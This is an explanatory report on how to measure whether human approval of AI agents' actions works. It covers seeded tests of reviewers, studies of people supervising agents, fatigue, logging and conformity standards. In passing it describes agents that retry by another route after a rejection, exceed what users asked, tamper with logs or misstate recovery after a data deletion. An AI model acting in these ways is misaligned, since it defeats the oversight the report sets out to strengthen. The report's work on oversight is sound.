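An approval gate can pass every test of its software and still release a fraudulent payment because the finance manager approves it. To learn how often that happens, the company has to test the manager too, with the screen, workload and time limits of the real job. Five measures cover most of what it needs to know:

- the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests the reviewer rejects
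- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good requests the reviewer rejects
- the time each decision takes
- the reviewer's workload, usually from a questionnaire about mental demand and effort
- how often a rejection leads to the right outcome

The last one is easy to forget. If the manager rejects a payment to a fraudster, the money must stay in the account and the real supplier must still get paid. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, describes a user who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on with another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

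### A seeded test

A seeded test places known bad requests among real ones to measure how many a reviewer catches. Suppose the company mixes 50 bad requests with 950 good ones, and the reviewer rejects 30 of the bad ones and 40 of the good ones. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46–72%, and the false-alarm rate is 4.2%.

The reviewer made the right decision 94% of the time. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have been right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here.

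The two rates also don't show how often a rejection is correct, because that depends on how common bad requests are. In this test, 30 of the 70 rejections were correct. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, the same reviewer would reject about 70 good requests for every bad one.

A seeded payment, like the deliberate errors that AESIA suggests, must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. To run the test during live work, the company would need software that discards every seeded request after the decision, without revealing to the reviewer which ones are seeded. The test would also take months, since 950 good requests would take 95 days to arrive at a rate of ten consequential requests a day. A session with old requests is faster, but reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

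The seeds should differ from one another, because fifty copies of the same forged invoice would measure only whether the reviewer recognises that forgery. The company could use ten changed account numbers, ten duplicate invoices and so on, although ten of each kind is too few to measure the detection rate for that kind precisely. It should also investigate the 40 rejected "good" requests, since the reviewer may have found a real fraud.

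How to fix a missed seed depends on why the reviewer missed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the evidence is available to the overseer, whether the overseer notices it and how the overseer interprets it. If the approval screen doesn't show that the account number changed two days ago, training the manager won't help much.

### Ability and readiness to reject

A reviewer can raise the catch rate simply by rejecting more requests. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to reject from the ability to tell good requests from bad ones. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people sorting images into hazardous and safe, gives the usual formula for that ability, called sensitivity or d′:

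d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For the reviewer above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.042) is −1.73, so d′ is about 2.0. A reviewer who guessed would have a d′ of 0.

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting a request:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

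A high c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. Three invented reviewers show how the two numbers differ.

| Reviewer | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 30 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| Equally able but warier | 42 of 50 | 154 of 950 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Less able and very wary | 42 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The first two need different instructions, while the third needs better evidence or more training. The company could not tell the second from the third by catch rate alone.

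*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion depends on what each error costs. Suppose a bad approval loses $48,000 and an unnecessary rejection costs $50 in phone calls and delay. In the test, the warier reviewer would prevent 12 more losses, worth $576,000, but raise 114 more false alarms, costing $5,700. Even if only one request in 1,000 were bad, the extra caution would save about $11,500 per 1,000 requests and cost about $6,000. The company should therefore tell the first reviewer to reject more readily.

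The formula assumes that good and bad requests vary equally around their averages, and it can't be used when a rate is 0 or 100%. The usual correction treats a reviewer who caught all 50 seeds as having caught 49.5.

### Where the objection to human oversight comes from

Much of the doubt about human approval goes back to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and sorted them by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

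Green then compares each approach with research on how people work with automated advice. An organization can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having a person approve everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and they often don't. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk-scoring software, but often to detain people it recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the policies that require meaningful input defines it precisely.

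He argues that such policies don't help, and that they do harm by making faulty software look safe and shifting the blame to junior staff. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval, before using an algorithm. A seeded test is one way to produce that evidence.

Green also cites a contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. His sources mostly concern predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The finance manager's task is easier because the manager can phone a supplier and ask for its account number, provided there is a reason to call. But an agent's request to pay is also a kind of advice, and people may defer to it for the same reasons.

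### Studies of people supervising agents

More recent experiments test people with agents directly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. Each person saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

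The table gives the results for each screen, with d′ and c calculated as if each group of 20 people were a single reviewer.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 68 of 120 (56.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
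| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 81 of 120 (67.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 1.6 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 91 of 120 (75.8%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

With more evidence, people were better at telling the requests apart and more willing to reject them. But decisions took about twice as long with the best screen as with the short description, and the average workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0.

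Most of the gain came from supplying the evidence. Whether organising it helped is less certain. After adjustment, people with the organised screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and warn that people may behave differently when bad requests are rare.

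Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group, which approved or denied each action, blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and let 94.1% of the necessary ones through. These results are close to the invented reviewer's.

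Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In this group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't requested the call but might well have welcomed it. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%. A seeded test therefore needs bad requests that everyone would agree are bad, or it will partly measure differences of opinion.

A second group in Yan's study set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead, so "allow" rules were not the main cause. Yan compares whole designs, so it is hard to tell what caused the result. Later recruitment also added people only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

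Watching an agent work differs from answering its requests. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. In 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent.

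However, they missed the manipulative design more often when supervising (66% of the time) than when working alone (59%). They often avoided harm by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, and some looked only at the product or tab the agent had chosen. They seem to have been more ready to stop the agent rather than better at detecting manipulation. That readiness would protect the purchasing company against an agent that behaved strangely, but not against one that made a normal-looking payment to the wrong account.

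People also have trouble checking an agent's finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, people used an agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices for an aquarium. They could read the agent's steps and intervene, but the results were still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipes and 10 of 12 at the ticket prices. One participant believed a log that listed three items in the shopping basket when the browser showed two.

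The third study tested a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Reviewers could therefore tell a company that a new screen helped even if they caught no more errors with it. The company should measure confidence separately for correct and incorrect decisions.

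### Fatigue, reported and modelled

All these experiments were short, so they show little about how people behave after months of approvals. Users' own accounts suggest that they become less careful. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. The same could be true of the experienced Claude Code users who let more sessions run without manual approval.

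*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Because the collection includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often unprompted actions or uninformative prompts lead to problems.

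Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking a person to review more of a system's actions can make the system less safe. The paper combines a measurement with a simulation, which deserve different levels of trust.

Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or fit to block. Three language models, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, then labelled the same actions as simulated reviewers. Their agreement was κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This figure does not measure agreement between people, but it does suggest that a seeded test should leave out borderline actions or ask several people to label them first.

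The simulation assumes that a reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, r is 100% up to request 25, 60% at request 45 and 20% from request 65 onwards.

Turan varied the share of actions that software sent to this reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When the software sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending more actions means fewer dangerous ones run without review, but sending too many exhausts the reviewer.

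Turan states that this result follows from the assumed decline. The direction is plausible, but the purchasing company cannot use the numbers directly, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation needed approval or blocking, compared with ten in a thousand at the company, and the simulated reviewer never rests. The score behind HEM's fatigue rule is also based on assumed numbers.

A company can look for fatigue by spreading its seeds through the working day. Suppose the reviewer in the first example caught 18 of 25 seeds (72%) in the first half of the session and 12 of 25 (48%) in the second. With so few seeds, chance could explain the drop, so the company would need to combine results from several sessions or reviewers.

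### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than fatigue. People maintain their judgement by doing the work, and an agent takes that work away. A manager who stops handling invoices gradually loses the sense of what a normal one looks like. As the agent improves, the manager gets less practice for the rare cases when it is wrong.

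The paper adds that bad oversight can also make the agent worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent teaches the model to write fluent requests. Later requests may then be easier to approve and harder to check.

Each step is credible, but the evidence for the whole chain is indirect, coming largely from older research on automation, studies of other uses of AI and users' own reports. One cited study measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from approving payments. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether reviewers get better or worse over a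 year. Repeating the same kind of seeded test every few months would answer that question.

Asking people to make fewer decisions is the most obvious remedy, and the time it saves is easy to calculate, as the comparison of per-tool rules showed. There is less evidence that it improves their decisions. A third group in Yan's study answered 10 requests instead of 18 because a model had already approved eight necessary actions. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, a slightly smaller share than the group that answered all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in longer sessions.

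Showing approvers better evidence has the strongest support, which comes from the experiment with four screens. But this can go wrong if a summary is false, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice.

Training and practice for overseers are sensible but largely untested with agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares overseers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and calls for overseers to show that they can override a system. The finance manager could process a few invoices by hand each week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The manager might look up the supplier's account number first, then compare it with the request.

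It suggests using missed seeds to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. But it acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they review to improve their scores. If missed seeds counted against a manager's pay, the safest course would be to reject almost everything. Recording false alarms as well would reveal such over-rejection.

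AI assistance could make the largest difference, at least for violations that software can recognise. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that conflict with the user's instructions. In tests without people, it cut the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor detected 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had a full record of events, but 63.8% when part of the record was missing.

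Assistance that recommends an answer is riskier. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require, even when their overall performance stays the same. A label such as "looks safe" could make the manager more reluctant to reject. The company should run its seeded test with and without the assistance to see whether d′ or c changes.

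### What the whole chain stops

Suppose classification flags 90% of harmful actions, the gate holds 99% of those and the reviewer rejects 60% of the harmful requests that arrive. The share stopped is:

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.53

| Stage | Rate | Which actions the rate applies to | Remaining from 100 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification flags the action | 90% | All harmful actions | 90 |
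| The gate holds it | 99% | Harmful actions that classification flagged | 89.1 |
| The reviewer rejects it | 60% | Harmful actions that the gate held | 53.5 |

About 47 of the 100 harmful actions take effect, so the chain stops about 53%. Classification misses 10, the gate fails to hold about 1, and the reviewer approves about 36. A perfect gate would raise the share stopped only to 54%, and perfect classification would raise it to 59%. If the reviewer matched the 75.8% rate of the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the chain would stop 68%. At the 45% rate of the group that saw only a short description, it would stop 40%.

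These calculations are valid only if the company measured each rate on actions like those that step handles in practice. The company may have measured the 60% with obvious forgeries, while the requests that actually reach the manager are subtler. The rates can also affect one another. If the company flagged every action, classification would miss nothing, but the manager would face 1,000 requests a day. If the catch rate then fell to 50%, the chain would stop just under 50%, less than before.

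The agent may also find another way to cause the same harm after a rejection. If it did so after 5% of rejections, the total would fall from 53% to 51%.

The company can check the calculation by testing the whole chain at once. In a copy of the payment system, a script would propose 100 harmful actions mixed in with normal ones. Classification, the gate and the manager would operate as usual, and the company would count how many harmful actions took effect. If 47 did, the chain would have stopped 53%, with a 95% interval of about 43–62%.

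## Who verifies the oversight, and what evidence do they need?

The purchasing company can run all these tests itself, but a customer, an insurer or a regulator may not want to rely on its account of the results. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product or organisation meets its requirements, and either the maker or an outside body can carry it out.

ISO/IEC DIS 24970, a 2025 draft standard on logging, distinguishes between audits conducted by the organisation itself, by a customer or other interested party, and by an independent auditor. The evidence examined matters at least as much as who conducts the audit. An independent auditor who reads only policies may learn less about whether oversight works than a company engineer who spends a day trying to get a payment past the approval gate.

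| | Self-assessment | Independent product test | Certification of a management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | The maker or the company using the agent | An outside tester | A certification body |
| What do they examine? | Whatever the company chooses | One version of the agent, with its tools | The organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews |
| What does a pass show about the $48,000 payment? | The gate stopped the attempts that staff made | The gate stopped the attempts that the tester made | The company has a process for choosing and checking its controls |
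| What is the main weakness? | Staff want to pass, and may overlook the routes they built | The agreed scope may leave out a route | Nobody may have tried the gate |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, the arrangements through which an organisation governs its use of AI. The AI Governance Handbook gives Anthropic and Changi Airport as examples of certified organisations. Because the standard has to suit organisations as different as an AI laboratory and an airport, it cannot specify how one payment gate should work.

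Suppose an auditor finds that the purchasing company's risk assessment lists unapproved payments as a risk, a named engineer is responsible for the gate, and managers review the test results every quarter. The company could deserve its certificate even if a payment tool installed last week has no gate, because the standard mainly requires a process that finds and corrects such defects. The auditor might discover the missing gate by sampling payment records.

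ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. It should make their audits more consistent, but the audits would still examine the process without testing the gate.

The certificate has some value for oversight, because a gate test soon goes out of date if nobody is responsible for repeating it. A buyer should ask for both the certificate and the latest test results.

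### Which route the AI Act allows

Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets different conformity assessment routes for different high-risk systems. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

| High-risk system | Route |
|---|---|
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, other than biometrics, such as the recruitment agent | The provider assesses itself |
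| Biometric systems | The provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body must take part |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws that the Act lists for this purpose, such as medical devices | The assessment that the product's own law requires, extended to the AI Act's requirements |

For the recruitment agent, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to test whether the agent can reject a candidate without a recruiter's decision. Authorities can investigate later, when the agent is already in use.

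An employer that builds its own recruitment agent can be the agent's only assessor, because a system that a company builds for its own use also counts as "put into service", according to the draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI providers.

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so the Act requires no conformity assessment for it. An outside check would happen only if a contract or an insurer required one, or if the company chose to have one.

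### What the presumption of conformity establishes

When a provider follows a harmonised standard, an authority presumes that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to each standard lists these requirements.

The presumption covers only what is on that list, and an authority can still show that a system breaks the law. It also depends on the product following the standard, which the provider of a recruitment agent assesses for itself. If prEN 18229-3 leaves it to the deployer to switch the gate on, the presumption does not cover whether the deployer does so.

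CEN's *Information technology* (2026) is the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but adoption by CEN does not itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act and defines quality in it as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. EN 18286 moved to formal approval in June 2026, but its catalogue entry still lists it as "Not Harmonized".

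### What a useful record holds

All these assessors need evidence of what happened to individual actions. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the identities that software and AI agents use, recommends recording the proposed action, the decision and the approver, then checking whether the completed change matches what was intended. AWS adds the reviewer's reason and the time. Assessors also need the risk classification and a copy of the request the approver saw.

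| Part of the record | Example | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay $48,000 to account A for a particular invoice | Whether anything changed later |
| Classification | Over the limit, under version 12 of the rules | Whether the software applied the right rule |
| What the approver saw | A saved copy of the request | Whether it showed that the account had changed two days earlier |
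| Decision | Approved by the finance manager at 10:42, with a reason | Whether an authorised person decided before the payment |
| Executed action | The call as the payment system received it | Whether it matches the approved call |
| Result | The ledger entry and the bank's confirmation | Whether the money moved, and only once |

If a manager approved a fraudulent request, an assessor cannot tell whether the manager was careless or the screen showed too little information without a copy of the request as it was displayed. Saving only the underlying data may not be enough, because the software might have cut off a long message or hidden the account number.

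To prevent the agent from tampering with this record, the harness and the payment system should each write entries to a store that the agent has no credential for. The store should allow new entries but not changes or deletions, and someone other than the agent's developers should administer it. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so that a missing entry breaks the chain of hashes. The agent's own explanation may help investigators, but it cannot replace these entries. After the Replit deletion, for example, the agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored.

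Even a protected log can miss a payment that bypassed the harness, so the assessor still has to compare it with the bank statement.

### What the logging standards contribute

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and two draft standards cover how to do this. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act.

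The ISO/IEC draft has a separate section on human oversight among its triggers for logging. Its examples include logging a user's override and a decision to approve a transaction, and it mentions screenshots as a possible form of log entry. It also requires the technical documentation to specify how failures are handled, such as what the AI system does when the log's memory is full. A tester could use this documentation to set the expected result for a test in which the approval log is unavailable.

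The draft allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system, so it does not settle whether the agent can reach it. The organisation must identify what protecting the log's integrity requires. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. VDE's summary of the information to log consists mostly of error details, along with times, components and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It does not include what an approver saw.

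If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the European draft requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For the recruitment agent, this could mean keeping the record of a rejection long after the candidate receives the email, since discrimination may only become visible across many decisions. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event, so a provider could log that an approval never arrived.

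For remote biometric identification, the law requires the log to identify the people who verified each match, and the draft has a separate clause on them. The log helps an assessor check whether two people confirmed each match, as the rule requires, but it does not show how carefully they looked.

By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and DIN lists a final draft of the European edition. prEN 18229-1 was still at the enquiry stage.

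### Requirements in OWASP's AISVS

OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, has published the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* for testing AI products. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and each requirement has one of three levels. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in real use.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard reports that the standard's chapter on agents requires human approval for high-impact actions and a way to shut agents down. An earlier OWASP outline had a chapter called "Human Oversight and Trust", which version 1.0 does not include. Beard argues that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work, and that AISVS supplies technical checks to go with them. His employer, LRQA, sells cybersecurity services, but the argument is sound.

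*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post from April, gives two numbers that matter most for an approval gate:

- **9.2.1** requires human approval for high-impact actions.
- **9.6.4** requires the application's own logic, never the model, to enforce access control.

OWASP warns that numbers may change between versions and recommends including the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". A company should check both numbers against version 1.0 before putting them in a contract.

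These requirements come close to the rule the purchasing company wants, but "high-impact" still needs a definition. A requirement can also be easy to verify without being demanding. For example, C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A schedule that replaced them every ten years would meet this requirement.

OWASP's *Preface* allows testing, inspection or audit to establish conformance, but inspection can miss faults. For example, LatticeFlow's automated check, *Human approval for high risk actions*, gives an agent a perfect score if every enabled tool either requires approval or is on a list of exceptions. In its example, all seven tools pass because three require approval, three are exempt and one is disabled. The check appears to read the agent's settings without trying to run a tool unapproved, so it would not detect an approval gate that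 fails open.

OWASP does not describe a certificate or a fixed retest interval for AISVS. A customer that wants either would have to specify in its contract who tests the product, what evidence the testers provide and when they retest.

### AIUC-1 and who profits from it

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard specifically for AI agents. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes it and issues the certificates.

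D003, on unsafe tool calls, seems to be the requirement closest to an approval gate. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, a software vendor's template for meeting it, blocks consequential actions that lack human approval. That is Aguardic's interpretation, so a buyer should check whether the standard itself requires approval or only some restriction on tools. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* also lists preventing unauthorised agent actions among the security requirements, B001 to B009.

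AIUC's D004 requires outside experts to evaluate an agent's tool calls at least every three months, including whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The evidence (D004.1) is a test report, and the company should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. The myctrl.tools copy is unofficial and predates AIUC's April and July 2026 revisions, so the current wording may differ.

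D004 is much closer to a test of the gate than ISO/IEC 42001 is. But the assessment also involves defining the scope of the tests, so the purchasing company should ask for the report itself and compare it with its own route inventory, model version and permissions.

Several businesses profit from certification. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes AIUC as a small commercial company. Sensiba, an audit firm, sells the assessment and writes the audit report, and AIUC then issues the certificate. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) promotes compliance software that supports the standard. An agent's maker gets a certificate to show customers. A strict auditor could lose that maker's business to a more lenient competitor.

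Insurance could counteract this pressure. Drata notes that AIUC-1 can be paired with insurance for AI, and an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want strict tests. But an insurer may care only about losses its policy covers. It can also limit its losses with exclusions or higher premiums, without making the gate safer.

In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends a common set of categories for AI incidents and near-misses. If certified and uncertified companies both reported incidents using these categories, outsiders could begin to check whether certification is associated with fewer failures.

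### When a result expires

A test result can become outdated long before the certificate does. Different changes affect different parts of the evidence.

| Change | What is now in doubt | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | How the agent behaves after a refusal, and any risk labels that a model assigns | The real agent in a test copy, and the classification tests |
| A new tool | Whether the route inventory is complete | The scripted attempts, on every route the tool adds |
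| A new permission or credential | Whether the payment system still rejects unapproved payments | The scripted attempts, with the new access |
| A heavier reviewer workload | How many bad requests the reviewer catches | The seeded test, at the new workload |

Replacing the model does not invalidate scripted tests of a gate with fixed rules, because those tests never used the model. The company can keep that evidence if the rest of the system has not changed. To be able to check this, it should record the versions of the model, tools and rules with each test result.

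Workload is the easiest change to overlook. If the company adds three similar agents, the finance manager may get 40 requests a day instead of 10, and the catch rate could fall even though no software version has changed.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". prEN 18229-1 repeats the Act's definition, which covers a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new tool might qualify, but a provider that planned for it may not need another assessment. Extra work for a recruiter would probably not qualify, because it changes the recruiter's job and not the AI system.

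### The cost of testing again

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the purchasing company's payments over the limit is fraudulent, and the manager catches 60% of those. The company makes five such payments a day, here assumed to be $48,000 each. If a change breaks the gate and payments go out unreviewed, the expected extra loss per day is:

5 × 0.001 × 0.60 × $48,000 = $144

Over the 90 days before the next quarterly test, the expected loss from a broken gate is about $13,000. If rerunning the scripts costs $500, it is worthwhile when the chance that the change broke the gate is above about 4%. A $30,000 outside test would cost more than the expected loss even if the gate were certain to be broken.

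If an attacker finds the open route, however, five fraudulent payments would cost $240,000, of which the manager would have stopped $144,000 on average. The outside test would then be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack succeeding before the next quarterly test were about 21%. All these costs and probabilities are invented, and a company should replace them with its own.

Scripted tests take little effort to repeat, so the company can run them automatically after every change to a tool, permission or rule, and the software can withhold the change until they pass. A seeded test takes reviewers' time, so the company could repeat it every few months and whenever the number of requests per reviewer rises by, for example, a quarter. It could reserve outside tests for a regular date and for major changes, such as giving the agent access to a second bank account. Until the outside test is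 complete, the agent can draft payments from the new account for a person to send.
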